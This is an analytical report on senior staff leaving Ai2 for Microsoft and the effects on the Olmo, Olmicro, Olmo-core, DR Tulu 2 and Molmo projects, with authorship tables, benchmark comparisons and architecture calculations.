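### What the ten did at Ai2

Ettinger and colleagues divide the work on Olmo 3 into nine areas and list the contributors to each. The table shows those roles alongside the positions the ten held at Ai2.

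| Person | Position at Ai2 | Credited work on Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ali Farhadi | Chief executive | Advice and strategy |
| Sophie Lebrecht | Chief operating officer | None |
| Hanna Hajishirzi | Senior director of AI, co-lead of Olmo and Tülu | Technical lead; advice and strategy |
| Ranjay Krishna | Director of PRIOR, the team behind Molmo | None |
| Luca Soldaini | Researcher | Technical lead; model design and training; data collection and curation; data for later training stages; evaluation |
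| Kyle Lo | Researcher | The same areas as Soldaini |
| Dirk Groeneveld | Researcher, engineering lead of OLMo in 2023 | Model design, infrastructure and training |
| Pete Walsh | Researcher | Model design, infrastructure and training |
| Matt Jordan | Researcher | Data collection and curation; data for later training stages |
| Jake Poznanski | Researcher | Data collection and curation |

Soldaini and Lo had the widest range, each appearing in six of the nine areas. No other author appears in more than four. Someone who works on a model's data, training and evaluation is well placed to tell why it does badly on a test, such as whether it saw too few examples of a skill or the test is unreliable. Ai2 can hire specialists in each area, but they will need time to learn how the areas affect one another.

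Poznanski is the first author of two papers on olmOCR, a tool that converts PDFs to plain text so that a model can learn from them. Olmo 3 was the first Olmo that could handle long documents, and the team needed a large supply of long texts to train it for that. They used olmOCR to extract these texts from academic PDFs. The resulting collection had 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, and Ettinger and colleagues call it the largest openly available for research on long texts. After training on a selection of these documents, Olmo 3 could take in about 65,000 tokens at once. Ai2 still has the tool and the documents, but it has lost the person who probably knew best how to improve them.

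Much of the other data work is deciding what to throw away. The first round of filtering cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion and cost only about $11,300 in cloud computing. The hard part was choosing the filters. The team tested an earlier dataset's rules for spotting bad sentences and found that only two improved the data. Ai2's current staff can reuse those choices, but a new kind of source, such as video transcripts or records of agents using tools, would need new ones.

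Groeneveld and Walsh's part of the project is harder to document. Pre-training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 9.5 days on 512 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, including time lost to crashes and other engineering problems. The team sometimes found ways to speed up a run while it was in progress. Published code helps a successor start such a run, but it helps less when a different cluster fails in a new way.

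The senior departures affected more than Olmo. The Olmo 3 report credits only Hajishirzi with both technical leadership and broader strategy, and she also co-led Tülu. Ai2 also lost two of its most senior computer vision specialists, Krishna and Farhadi. Farhadi led the institute's vision research before he became chief executive, according to Ai2's biography page, *Ali Farhadi*. Krishna is the only one of the ten known to have led work on Molmo, so the multimodal group seems to have lost its director but few of its other members. GeekWire's March report on the leadership change named no replacement for Lebrecht.

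### How much of the Olmo 3 team left

The Olmo 3 report lists 67 authors and marks 30 of them as core contributors, for "sustained, significant contributions critical to the success" of the project. All six researchers whom GeekWire added to its count in May are core contributors, as is Nathan Lambert, who also left but did not join Microsoft. The shares below depend a good deal on whether they are calculated from all 67 authors or only the 30 core contributors.

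| Group | Size | Went to Microsoft | Known to have left, with Lambert | Not known to have left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 67 | 8 (12%) | 9 (13%) | 58 |
| Core contributors | 30 | 6 (20%) | 7 (23%) | 23 |
| Core contributors whose only listed affiliation is Ai2 | 22 | 5 (23%) | 6 (27%) | 16 |
| Technical leads | 5 | 3 (60%) | 4 (80%) | 1 |

The project lost a much larger share of its leaders than of the people who worked on it day to day. Pradeep Dasigi is the only technical lead not known to have left. If all the other core contributors had stayed, Ai2 would still have had more than three-quarters of that group, a large and experienced team for a nonprofit.

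The losses were also uneven across the work. Microsoft hired four of the ten people credited with collecting data for the base models, four of the 14 who curated it, and four of the 14 who worked on model design, infrastructure and training. It hired none of the 16 credited with post-training methods and infrastructure, although one of them, Lambert, also left Ai2. None of the five people who set up and supported the computing systems is known to have left. This fits GeekWire's description of the leavers as the core of the Olmo effort, if "the Olmo effort" means pre-training. Ai2's post-training group lost its leaders, Hajishirzi and Lambert, but apparently kept most of its researchers.

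At most 23 core contributors remained, because GeekWire's count would not include anyone who left quietly for another company or a university.

An author list is also an imperfect record of a workforce. Eight of the 67 authors list no affiliation with Ai2, and eight of the 30 core contributors list a university as well as the institute. Some of these may be students or visitors who would have moved on anyway, so the table has a separate row for people who list only Ai2. But that row leaves out Lo, who also lists the University of Washington and was one of the most important people on the project. Papers also appear months after much of the work is done, so a few authors may have left before the report came out. Ettinger and colleagues note that people often contributed across formal team boundaries, so the count for each area is approximate.

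### Coordination and recruitment

Lambert's farewell essay suggests that persuading colleagues to work together mattered a great deal, though the contribution lists don't credit anyone for it. In the summer of 2024 Lambert began "rounding everyone up" for the project that became Tülu 3. While finishing the post-training of Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, Lambert sent 40% more Slack messages than anyone else at Ai2 and won an internal award called "The Cat Herder". Lambert also helped Ai2 learn how to publicize its releases. People have told Lambert that they would not know of the institute without Lambert's newsletter, a claim Lambert considers overblown but partly true.

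Lambert joined Ai2 in October 2023 after meeting Soldaini at a machine learning conference in Hawaii that year, where Soldaini mentioned that the institute was hiring. Strong researchers attract others, so losing several at once can make it harder to replace any of them. Ai2's public work partly offsets this. Lambert recently visited a leading university where many graduate students said they were building on Olmo, and such students could join Ai2 already knowing its models and code.

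Even good recruits may take a while to produce a large project. Lambert writes in Interconnects that it often takes a year of building relationships and direction before big successes are possible. Tülu 3, for example, came out about a year after Lambert arrived. On that schedule, people hired to replace those who left in March and the spring would do their first major work in 2027. Someone returning to Ai2 could be quicker because they would already know many of their colleagues.

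### Who leads the research

Iz Beltagy is the most important returnee. Ai2's *Our new CEO, a Best Paper Award at CVPR* (July 2023) announced a podcast episode about OLMo with Beltagy as the project's research lead and Groeneveld as its engineering lead. Groeneveld is now at Microsoft, and Beltagy is back at Ai2 as research lead on OMAI. If Dasigi has also stayed, Ai2 has two people who have led Olmo at different times, which puts it in a better position than the count of technical leads alone suggests.

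Noah Smith, the senior research director who leads OMAI, is now the most senior figure known to remain from the Olmo 3 project. The Olmo 3 report credits him with advice and strategy, so his role there was closer to Farhadi's than to Soldaini's. Dieter Fox heads the robotics team, according to Ai2's job advertisement *Lead Technical Program Manager, Robotics*, which also sets out the team's aims for 2027. The advertisement gives model training as an example of the other programs the new hire may later help run, so Ai2 evidently expects that work to continue in some form.

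It is less clear who has taken over from Hajishirzi on Olmo and from Krishna on Molmo. Ai2 did not name a head of either family when it announced a week of language and multimodal releases on 30 November. Beltagy's role on OMAI overlaps with Olmo but isn't necessarily the same job. Ai2 may have appointed leaders without publicizing it, or divided the work among several people. Either would work, but without publicly named successors, it is harder for outside researchers and possible recruits to judge who sets the models' direction.

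### Peter Clark and the search for a chief executive

Clark has run Ai2 since March. He received his PhD in 1991 and was an Associate Technical Fellow at Boeing before helping to found the institute. His long-running project there, Aristo, had a team of 15 working on AI agents that can reason, explain their conclusions and keep improving, particularly in scientific discovery. Clark has published more than 250 papers and won five best-paper awards.

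Clark has plenty of scientific experience, but in a different part of the field from the people who left. Olmo 3 lists 67 authors, including Farhadi but not Clark. His background fits Ai2's work on scientific agents better than it fits large-scale pre-training, and he will have to rely on others for technical decisions about Olmo. That need not be a serious weakness in a chief executive if Ai2 has enough people to advise him.

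Clark's first interim term suggests that the institute can start ambitious work under a temporary leader. OLMo already had its research and engineering leads by the end of that ten-month term in July 2023. But the earlier handover was less disruptive. Etzioni planned to stay on as a board member, an adviser and technical director of Ai2's startup incubator, according to GeekWire's *Apple machine learning leader Ali Farhadi named CEO of Allen Institute*. Farhadi left both his job and the board, and several senior researchers left around the same time.

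Ai2 had announced no permanent chief executive by early December 2026. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai*, an online profile that cites figures from August, describes Clark as interim. His second term has now lasted almost nine months, so this search has not yet taken longer than the last one. But the delay may do more harm this time, because Ai2 has research leaders to replace and its main backer has reportedly begun asking for proposals. Senior recruits will probably want to know who will be in charge and which projects that person will support.

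The board wants a chief executive with scientific depth, a commitment to open science and nonprofit management experience. The last is notable because Farhadi came to the job from Apple. Bill Hilf, the chair, told GeekWire that building an open community is harder than people think, but he did not mention experience of training large models. This slightly supports the redirection view, though a chief executive good at fundraising and recruiting could also do a lot for Olmo without having trained a model.

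### The board

Hilf has close ties to the Allen estate. On an older list of directors from about 2024, Ai2's *Board of Directors*, he is chief executive of Vale Group, the new name of Paul Allen's company Vulcan. The other directors at that time were:

- Jody Allen, trustee of Paul Allen's trust
- Ana Mari Cauce, then president of the University of Washington
- Hope Cochran of Madrona Venture Group, an investment firm
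- Steve Hall of Cercano Management, another investment firm
- Ed Lazowska of the University of Washington
- Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft Research & Incubations

As a Microsoft executive, Lee would have had an obvious conflict of interest if he had been on Ai2's board while Microsoft was recruiting its leaders, but he had probably left before then. In February 2026, Ai2's *About us* listed directors' titles that matched Allen, Cauce, Lazowska, Farhadi and the two investors, and none was from Microsoft. This is not conclusive, because the text also omitted Hilf, who was certainly chair in March.

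Ai2 and Microsoft had other links. Microsoft's chief scientific officer sits on Ai2's scientific advisory board, and the Olmo 3 team thanked Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, for contributing to its results. These links would have made it easier for each side to know the other's work. There is no evidence that any director or adviser helped Microsoft recruit.

By late November, Ai2's *About us* page no longer listed Farhadi or either investor, leaving Allen, Cauce and Lazowska. Hilf was also missing, but the page had omitted him while he was known to be chair, so his absence is no sign that he has stepped down. Unless Ai2 has added unlisted directors, the board that will choose the next chief executive is smaller than the one in place when Farhadi left and has fewer members from business.

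Jody Allen may now have more influence over the choice. She also chairs the Fund for Science and Technology, so she has a say in both Ai2's plans and its main source of funding. A candidate who wanted to train another large Olmo could find out early whether the fund was likely to support it. But if the fund does prefer applied work, the other directors may hesitate to appoint someone whose plans depend on changing the fund's priorities.

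## What happened to the open language models

Ai2 has not released a successor to Olmo 3, but on 9 October 2026 it wrote in a blog post about the language-modeling conference COLM that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training". The language models Ai2 has released since the departures are far smaller than the largest Olmo 3, although its new training software can handle far larger ones.

| Date | Release | Size | Timing |
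|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | Olmo 3 | 7 billion and 32 billion parameters | Before the departures |
| 12 December 2025 | Olmo 3.1 | Mainly 32 billion | Before the departures |
| 5 March 2026 | Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | One week before staff learned that Farhadi was leaving |
| 1 October 2026 | Olmo-core 3 | Training software, measured on models of up to 1.2 trillion | After, but partly the work of people who left |
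| 30 November 2026 | Olmicro | Five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion | After the departures |
| 1 December 2026 | DR Tulu 2 | 4 billion | After the departures |

### Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1

Ai2 made several finished models from the Olmo 3 base models. The Think versions write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct versions answer directly. Olmo 3.1 added a better 32-billion-parameter Think model and the first Instruct model of that size.

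The table compares Olmo 3.1 Think with three other models: its predecessor, a larger fully open model from LLM360, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3. The scores come from Ettinger and colleagues, and higher is better.

| Test | Olmo 3.1 Think (32 billion) | Olmo 2 Instruct (32 billion) | LLM360 K2-V2 (70 billion) | Qwen 3 (32 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition math) | 78.1 | 0.9 | 70.3 | 70.9 |
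| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 10.6 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 36.4 | 57.7 | 37.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 57.5 | 36.4 | 64.0 | 67.3 |

Olmo 3.1 did better than Qwen 3 on math and following instructions, but worse on programming and on both tests of knowledge. Ai2 trained it on about one-sixth as many tokens, which may explain part of the gap in knowledge. Olmo 3.1 also did much better than Olmo 2 on math, partly because it reasons at length before answering, which the Olmo 2 model in the table didn't do.

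Some of the gains came from simply training for longer. Between the November and December releases, the team continued reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model, which Ai2 says added more than 20 points on IFBench and at least five on AIME. Ai2's post-training recipe had not reached its limit when Olmo 3 first came out, and extending the training was fairly cheap.

The release also included RL-Zero, a set of models for studying reinforcement learning. Researchers often try new methods on an open-weight model whose training data is secret. If that data contained the test questions, even meaningless rewards can raise the score, because the training only has to bring out answers the model has memorized. For RL-Zero, Ai2 removed overlaps between the practice questions and the earlier training data and published both, so other researchers can check whether a method has taught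 the model anything.

### Olmo Hybrid

Olmo Hybrid matters for judging Ai2's present work because both Olmicro and the next Olmo use its design. Most language models are *transformers*, whose attention layers look back at every earlier token. This makes them good at recalling details, but doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation attention needs. A *recurrent* layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, called a state, and updates it after each token. That suits a task like following a chess game, in which the current position matters more than the exact list of moves. However, the summary can't hold every detail of a long text.

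A hybrid model has both recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid repeats a pattern of three recurrent layers and one attention layer. Its recurrent layers use a design called Gated DeltaNet. At each token, a Gated DeltaNet layer slightly weakens its old state, changes what it had stored under similar labels, and adds the new information.

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the new hybrid model with Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters. The hybrid reached the same MMLU score with 49% fewer training tokens. The two models train at about the same speed, so it also needed about half the computing. After all stages of base training, the hybrid scored 41.7 on MMLU Pro, a harder version of the test, against 37.2 for Olmo 3.

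The gains were largest on long texts. On RULER, a test of how well a model uses a long text, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. When Merrill and colleagues prepared both models for long texts in the same way, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for about six points of the improvement and a newer preparation method accounts for the other eight. Olmo 3 was slightly better at 4,000 tokens and on two tests of coding and math that the team had not used while developing it.

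The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the hybrid learned from the improved data mix that the team had prepared for the larger Olmo 3, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026). Better data may therefore explain some of its advantage. Smaller experiments with matched conditions also favored the hybrid. Ai2 used them to predict that the saving in tokens would grow with size, from a factor of about 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to about 1.9 at 70 billion, but it acknowledged that the differences between the fitted curves were not statistically conclusive. The prediction is a reason to try the design at scale, and the next Olmo will be a much better test of it.

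Ai2 never finished Olmo Hybrid the way it finished Olmo 3. At the launch, Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* described three experimental post-trained versions and promised a reasoning model soon. Ai2's model card, *OLMo Hybrid 7B*, lists a reasoning version whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning, and no version that has completed reinforcement learning. This fits Lambert's recollection that no big post-training project got going after Olmo 3.

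Microsoft hired five of the paper's authors: Hajishirzi, Soldaini, Lo, Groeneveld and Walsh. None of them was among its six core contributors, so Ai2 may have kept more of its knowledge of hybrid models than of pre-training in general. Ai2 also continued to study the model. In June, its *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared the predictions of Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid token by token to find where Olmo Hybrid's advantage comes from.

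### Olmicro

Olmicro is the first family of language models that Ai2 has trained from scratch and released since the departures. Its largest member has about a twelfth as many parameters as the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Ai2 built Olmicro for researchers who had asked for small models they could study on modest hardware, so its size doesn't necessarily mean Ai2 is retreating. Many researchers still relied on Pythia, a family of models from 2023. Pythia's largest model does little better than guessing on MMLU and can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, compared with about 64,000 for every Olmicro model.

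Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* gives the model sizes as 275 million, 450 million, 810 million, 1.4 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. Pre-training the smallest took about a day on one server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, or roughly 190 chip-hours. A university laboratory with one such server could repeat that. The largest took about a week on 16 servers, or 21,500 chip-hours. The final training runs for Olmo 3 used 1.49 million chip-hours on older, slower chips.

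Ai2 tested the models alongside 37 other open base models. Olmicro 2.7B averaged 56.5 over five groups of tasks, almost matching the 56.7 of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more than twice as many tokens. Among models that used a similar amount of computing, only Falcon-H1 scored higher. These results are good for the size, and are evidence that the people now at Ai2 can still produce a competitive base model, at least on a small scale.

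Ai2 also fitted a trend line to the scores of the family's four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Developers rely on this kind of forecast when they test an idea on small models before paying to train a large one.

The larger models were also trained on much more text, which is a weakness for research. Pre-training ranged from 423 billion tokens to 5.07 trillion, a factor of 12. If a skill appears only in the largest model, a researcher can't tell from the finished models whether size or extra text produced it. The 1,707 checkpoints help because researchers can use them to compare models after the same number of tokens. But at 423 billion tokens the largest model had completed only about 8% of its pre-training, so even this comparison is between models at different stages of pre-training.

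Olmicro makes experiments like the one on the capital of France much cheaper. Researchers could run the same test on models of several sizes and see whether the smaller ones depend more on a few documents. Repeating the test with a model as large as Olmo 3 32B would be too expensive for most universities.

### How the hybrid design saves memory

In Olmicro, one layer in five uses full attention and the other four are recurrent. This saves memory because an attention layer must store numbers for every token it has processed, while a recurrent layer's state stays the same size. The calculation below estimates the saving for a 30-layer model, using the layer sizes that Merrill and colleagues give for a common, efficient form of attention and for Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers.

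1. An attention layer stores 2,048 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, that is 4 KiB.
2. A text of about 64,000 tokens (65,536, to be exact) therefore takes up 256 MiB, or 0.25 GiB, in each attention layer.
3. If all 30 layers used attention, the total would be 30 × 0.25 = 7.50 GiB.
4. With attention in only one layer in five, six layers need this storage, for a total of 6 × 0.25 = 1.50 GiB.
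5. Each of the 24 recurrent layers stores about 553,000 numbers, whatever the length of the text. At four bytes per number, they need about 0.05 GiB together.

The estimated memory therefore falls 79%, from 7.50 GiB to 1.55 GiB. For a text twice as long, the hybrid would need 3.05 GiB and the all-attention model 15 GiB.

The model's weights also need memory, about 5 GiB for 2.7 billion parameters at two bytes each. With a text of 64,000 tokens, the total would be about 12.5 GiB with attention in every layer and 6.6 GiB with the hybrid design. Other overheads would add to both figures, but the hybrid could plausibly run on an ordinary graphics card with 8 GiB of memory. This fits Olmicro's purpose of letting people with modest equipment study long texts.

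### DR Tulu 2

A *deep research agent* answers a question by searching, reading and searching again, then writing up its findings. DR Tulu 2 does this with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* reports that it beat other open agents on nine of ten tests of web, financial and scientific research. It averaged 9.7 points more than Tongyi DeepResearch, the strongest earlier open agent, and scored more than eight points higher than an agent built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which has 30 times as many parameters.

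The main advance in DR Tulu 2 is how Ai2 trained it. An agent learns by attempting thousands of research tasks, often with more than 100 searches per attempt, so one training run can involve about 10 million searches. Agents usually send these to a commercial search service, which charges for each search and limits how many it answers per second. DR-Anything, the software behind DR Tulu 2, instead downloads the relevant web pages beforehand and builds a private search engine for them. It also writes the practice questions and the grading criteria.

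In Ai2's experiments, this cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. It also cut the agent's average wait for searches from 186 seconds per attempt on the live web to 0.8 seconds. The time saved is probably worth more than the fees, because expensive chips can sit idle while an agent waits. The shorter waits let Ai2 train the agent on harder tasks, with up to 150 uses of its search and reading tools in one attempt. Some earlier open agents had trained with as few as ten.

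An agent trained on a fixed collection of pages could learn habits that don't work on the live web, where pages change and searches fail. Ai2 found no loss of performance when DR Tulu 2 moved to the live web, and as few as 100 practice questions were enough to improve an agent on a new kind of research. The headline results compare DR Tulu 2 with other open agents, so they don't show that it can match the best commercial ones.

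The agent partly counters Lambert's judgment that open post-training was falling further behind, because it is a strong, openly documented example of training on tasks with many steps. But it uses a small model and handles only one type of task, whereas Olmo 3's post-training had to improve math, coding, conversation and several other skills together.

Outsiders can also learn less about pre-training from the 4-billion-parameter model than from Olmicro. No Olmo or Olmicro model is that size, so Ai2 probably started from another developer's base model. If so, outsiders can repeat the training in the simulated environments but may not be able to trace what the model learned before that.

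### Olmo-core 3

The largest project Ai2 has completed since March is a new version of its training software, Olmo-core, for *mixture-of-experts* models. An ordinary model like Olmo 3 uses all of its layers' parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some large parts of the network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. For example, a layer may have 128 experts and use four. This lets the model store much more than an ordinary model without needing much more computation for each token.

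Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently than the amount of computation suggests, because the chips still have to store and update every expert. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ai2's older software slowed down as experts were added, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. The older software collected the model's weights from across the cluster for every small batch of text, then discarded them. The new software leaves the experts in place and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

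Tao and colleagues measured training speeds for models from 12.9 billion parameters on 16 chips to 1.2 trillion on 512. A short capacity test reached 2.38 trillion parameters. These were measurements of the software, and Ai2 has not released models of those sizes. The configurations also differed in batch size and numerical precision, so the results don't show how speed changes with size alone.

Even so, they give some idea of what Ai2 could now train. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so pre-training Olmo 3 32B on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed Tao and colleagues recorded for the 1.2-trillion-parameter model, 512 B300 chips would do that much computation in about 28 days. The original run took more than six weeks, mostly on 1,024 older chips. Crashes and other interruptions would lengthen a real run,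 but Ai2 no longer needs as many chips to match the computation used for its last flagship model.

The report also describes what went wrong, which is useful to a team that has lost experienced members. It covers six attempted improvements that Ai2 did not adopt, including methods that overlapped communication and computation but slowed both. Another problem was that a router can learn to reduce the penalty for overloading a few experts while making the imbalance worse. Tao and colleagues call this "Token Gerrymandering". Their evidence is a worked mathematical example and one training run, so it isn't clear how common the problem is.

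However, Olmo-core 3 is weaker evidence of Ai2's present ability than its release date suggests. A note in the report marks five of its 11 authors as having done the work while at Ai2, which implies that they have since left. Three of them, Hajishirzi, Groeneveld and Walsh, are at Microsoft. Tao, the lead author and main developer, gives a University of Washington address and may have been at Ai2 only temporarily. The fifth, Tyler Romero, was a core contributor to both Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid but was not among those GeekWire counted at Microsoft. With Romero's exit, at most 22 of the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3 remain at Ai2.

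Ai2 has kept Beltagy and Akshita Bhagia, two of the other authors, and it has the code. Tao and colleagues also used AI tools to help write the software and manage experiments. Such tools may help a smaller team maintain a complicated system, although people still have to decide what to build and notice when a result is wrong.

### The next Olmo

Ai2 has said that its next flagship will be a hybrid model, like Olmo Hybrid, and also a mixture of experts. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes the new software as one of the core systems behind the model. The October announcement did not give a parameter count or a release date, and Ai2 had not released the model by 5 December.

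Lucas Beyer had asked whether Olmo models trained from scratch were coming to an end. The announcement shows that Ai2 is still training them. Ai2 also rejected upcycling, a shortcut in which a developer turns an existing ordinary model into a mixture of experts. Tao and colleagues explain that in an earlier Ai2 study, the early advantage from upcycling did not last through a longer training run.

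The timing fits a more ambitious model, but also a slower team. Olmo 3 32B Think took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation. By 5 December, 57 days had passed since Ai2 wrote that the next model was in pre-training. The new run may be larger, it may have had problems, or Ai2 may still be working on the later stages. A year has passed since Olmo 3, which is about the gap between the last two generations. The next Olmo is therefore a little late by Ai2's recent standards, but not late enough to show that the departures caused a serious delay.

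The evidence now favors the view that Ai2 has kept its ambitions, and Hilf's promise in March that work on Olmo would continue has held up. A laboratory turning toward small and specialized models would have little reason to build software for trillion-parameter models, and even less to begin another flagship. The case for a retreat rests mostly on what Ai2 has released so far. Since March it has published no general-purpose language model larger than 2.7 billion parameters, and it has not finished a reasoning version of Olmo Hybrid. A laboratory that was retreating would have much the same record.

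Whether Ai2 still has the expertise is less clear. Olmicro shows that the current team can run a complete training project and predict its results. But a mixture-of-experts model can fail in ways that a small model can't, and the people who wrote much of the new training software have left. If the next Olmo clearly improves on Olmo 3, the view that the departures were a loss will look much weaker.

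### Marin and Nemotron

When Olmo 3 came out, Ai2 had the strongest fully open base models, ahead of those from Stanford's Marin project. Marin has since trained a much larger model, Marin 535B-A23B, which has 535 billion parameters and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the model finished pre-training on 5 November, after 18 trillion tokens.

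| Model | Total parameters | Used for each token | Pre-training tokens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | Released in November 2025 |
| Marin "Snowball" | 67 billion | 2 billion | 10 trillion | Released in October 2026 |
| Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 23 billion | 18 trillion | Finished pre-training in November 2026 |
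| Next Olmo | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | In pre-training by October 2026 |

The two models differ less in training computation than in total parameters. By the same rule of thumb, the new Marin model took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, 2.4 times as many as Olmo 3 32B. At the top speed Tao and colleagues measured, 512 chips could do that many in about 65 days. Ai2's software is therefore good enough for a run on this scale, if Ai2 can keep that many chips busy for two months or more.

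Marin's progress also weakens Hilf's argument that extreme-scale model work is very hard to do inside a nonprofit. Marin is an open project with nonprofit funding, run largely by Stanford and an organization called Open Athena. Dial writes that the team received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in July and planned about 80 days of training. That comes to 1.47 million chip-hours, almost the same as the final runs for Olmo 3, although the newer chips do more work in an hour. A nonprofit can evidently train a model with 535 billion parameters if somebody supplies the chips. Hilf may have meant a larger scale than that, though, since companies' budgets are so much larger.

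The two groups ran into similar engineering problems. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) explains that Marin also moved from collecting weights to keeping the experts in place. This let it train a model with 535 billion parameters instead of 360 billion, with about the same number in use for each token. As a compromise, Marin gave each expert a fixed capacity, so the software dropped 3.4% of the assignments of tokens to experts. Marin publishes these choices, so Ai2 can learn from them, and Marin can also learn from Olmo-core 3.

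Marin's post-training is less advanced. Its first serious attempt, Snowball, came out on 29 October. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) rates it about as good as GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, and nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. This agrees with Lambert's view that all developers of fully open models have fallen behind in post-training, whatever happened at Ai2. Ettinger and colleagues did not include GPT-OSS in their main comparison, so the two sets of results don't show whether Snowball is better than Olmo 3.

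Marin's development is unusually public. Before a big run, the team publishes a forecast of the result, and anyone can follow the training live. Researchers from outside Stanford and Open Athena made substantial contributions to Snowball for the first time. Ai2's finished models are just as easy to study because of its data and checkpoints, but outsiders can't yet judge how the next Olmo is going.

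Nvidia's Nemotron models are a different kind of competition because Nvidia has far more money than Ai2. Nvidia released Nemotron 3, which has a hybrid mixture-of-experts design, on 15 December 2025, according to Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs*. Ai2 has chosen the same type of design for the next Olmo, so the design alone won't set Olmo apart. Its advantage for researchers will have to come from how much Ai2 publishes and how carefully it tests each choice. Ai2 also depends on Nvidia, which helps to fund OMAI and makes the Blackwell Ultra chips in the project's new computing cluster.

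Ai2 is no longer the obvious leader among builders of fully open models, at least in scale. This partly supports Farhadi's remark that there are now more credible Western open-source models. If Ai2 stopped building Olmo, researchers would still have Marin, but they would lose a long series of closely related models in which comparing two, such as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, can isolate the effect of a single change.

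### Who uses Olmo

Google's reproduction of Olmo 3 is the clearest recent sign that Ai2's openness is useful to others. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google's training software on Google's own chips. The team needed a modern, independently built model with complete records to compare its results against. It repeated the first two stages of Olmo 3's base training from scratch, and the resulting model matched Olmo 3 on data that neither had seen in training.

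University researchers use the same material to study how models acquire their skills. In August, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* described a project that traced models' social reasoning to the training text behind it. Dialogue-heavy writing about personal relationships had an unusually strong influence. Ai2 also cites outside studies of unintended behavior and of models' reuse of human writing.

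In October, *Nature* published work by Ai2 researchers on Bolmo, a method for converting an existing language model to read individual bytes instead of fragments of words. The conversion needs only a fairly short period of additional training, so other groups can try it without training a new model.

All this use is weak evidence of how the departures affected Ai2, because outside projects usually begin months after a model comes out. The Google engineers chose a model that Ai2 had released in November 2025, when Hajishirzi and the rest of the Olmo team were still there. Downloads are weak evidence too, since people could go on downloading Olmo 3 for years even if Ai2 never trained another large model. A download also doesn't show whether the person used the training data or only wanted a free chatbot.

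## What happened to the multimodal and robotics models

Ai2 released Molmo 3, a new generation of its main multimodal family, on 3 December 2026, a little over eight months after the news that Ranjay Krishna, who had led Molmo's development, was going to Microsoft. Ai2 also released two web agents and several robotics projects during those months, but the old team had largely finished some of that work before Krishna left. The language program has not got as far, since the next Olmo isn't out yet.

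The last column of the table gives an estimate of when Ai2 did most of the work on each release, based on dates, author lists and the rival models it was tested against.

| Date | Release | What it does | When Ai2 did most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | Molmo 2 | Answers questions about images and video | Before the departures |
| 24 March 2026 | MolmoWeb | Operates web pages | Before |
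| 5 May 2026 | MolmoAct 2 | Controls robots | Mostly before |
| June 2026 | MolmoMotion | Predicts how objects will move | Unclear |
| November 2026 | ToyBlocks | Simulates tasks for robots | Probably after |
| 2 December 2026 | MolmoWeb 2 | Operates web pages | Mostly after |
| 3 December 2026 | Molmo 3 | Adds 3D understanding to Molmo 2's skills | Mostly after, using some earlier methods |

### Molmo as Krishna left it

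Molmo 2 can answer questions about an image, a set of images or a video, both in words and by pointing. If someone asks how many times a robot picks up a block, the model can mark where and when each grasp happens, so the person can check the count. It can also track an object through a video.

*Molmo2* (Clark, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly standard design. (The first author is Christopher Clark, not Ai2's interim chief executive.) A vision encoder turns each picture into numerical features, a connector condenses them, and a language model processes the result along with the text. The model samples two video frames per second. With the 128-frame limit used in most of its training, it samples clips longer than 64 seconds at a lower rate.

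The team trained Molmo 2 in three stages, first on captioning still images and pointing at things in them, then on a wide mix of image, video and text tasks, and finally, for a short period, on longer inputs.

Much of the effort went into nine new datasets. For one, annotators described videos aloud, because people give more detail when they speak than when they type. Other models then tidied and extended the descriptions to an average of 924 words per video, compared with 547 in the most detailed earlier dataset that Clark and colleagues cite. The team used no proprietary vision models to make its data, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted some answers from written captions for annotators to correct.

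Molmo 2 was strongest at locating things. It scored 38.4 on video pointing and 56.2 on tracking, compared with 20.0 and 41.1 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. It also counted objects and events in videos more accurately than Alibaba's Qwen3-VL (35.5% versus 29.6%), though it was still wrong most of the time.

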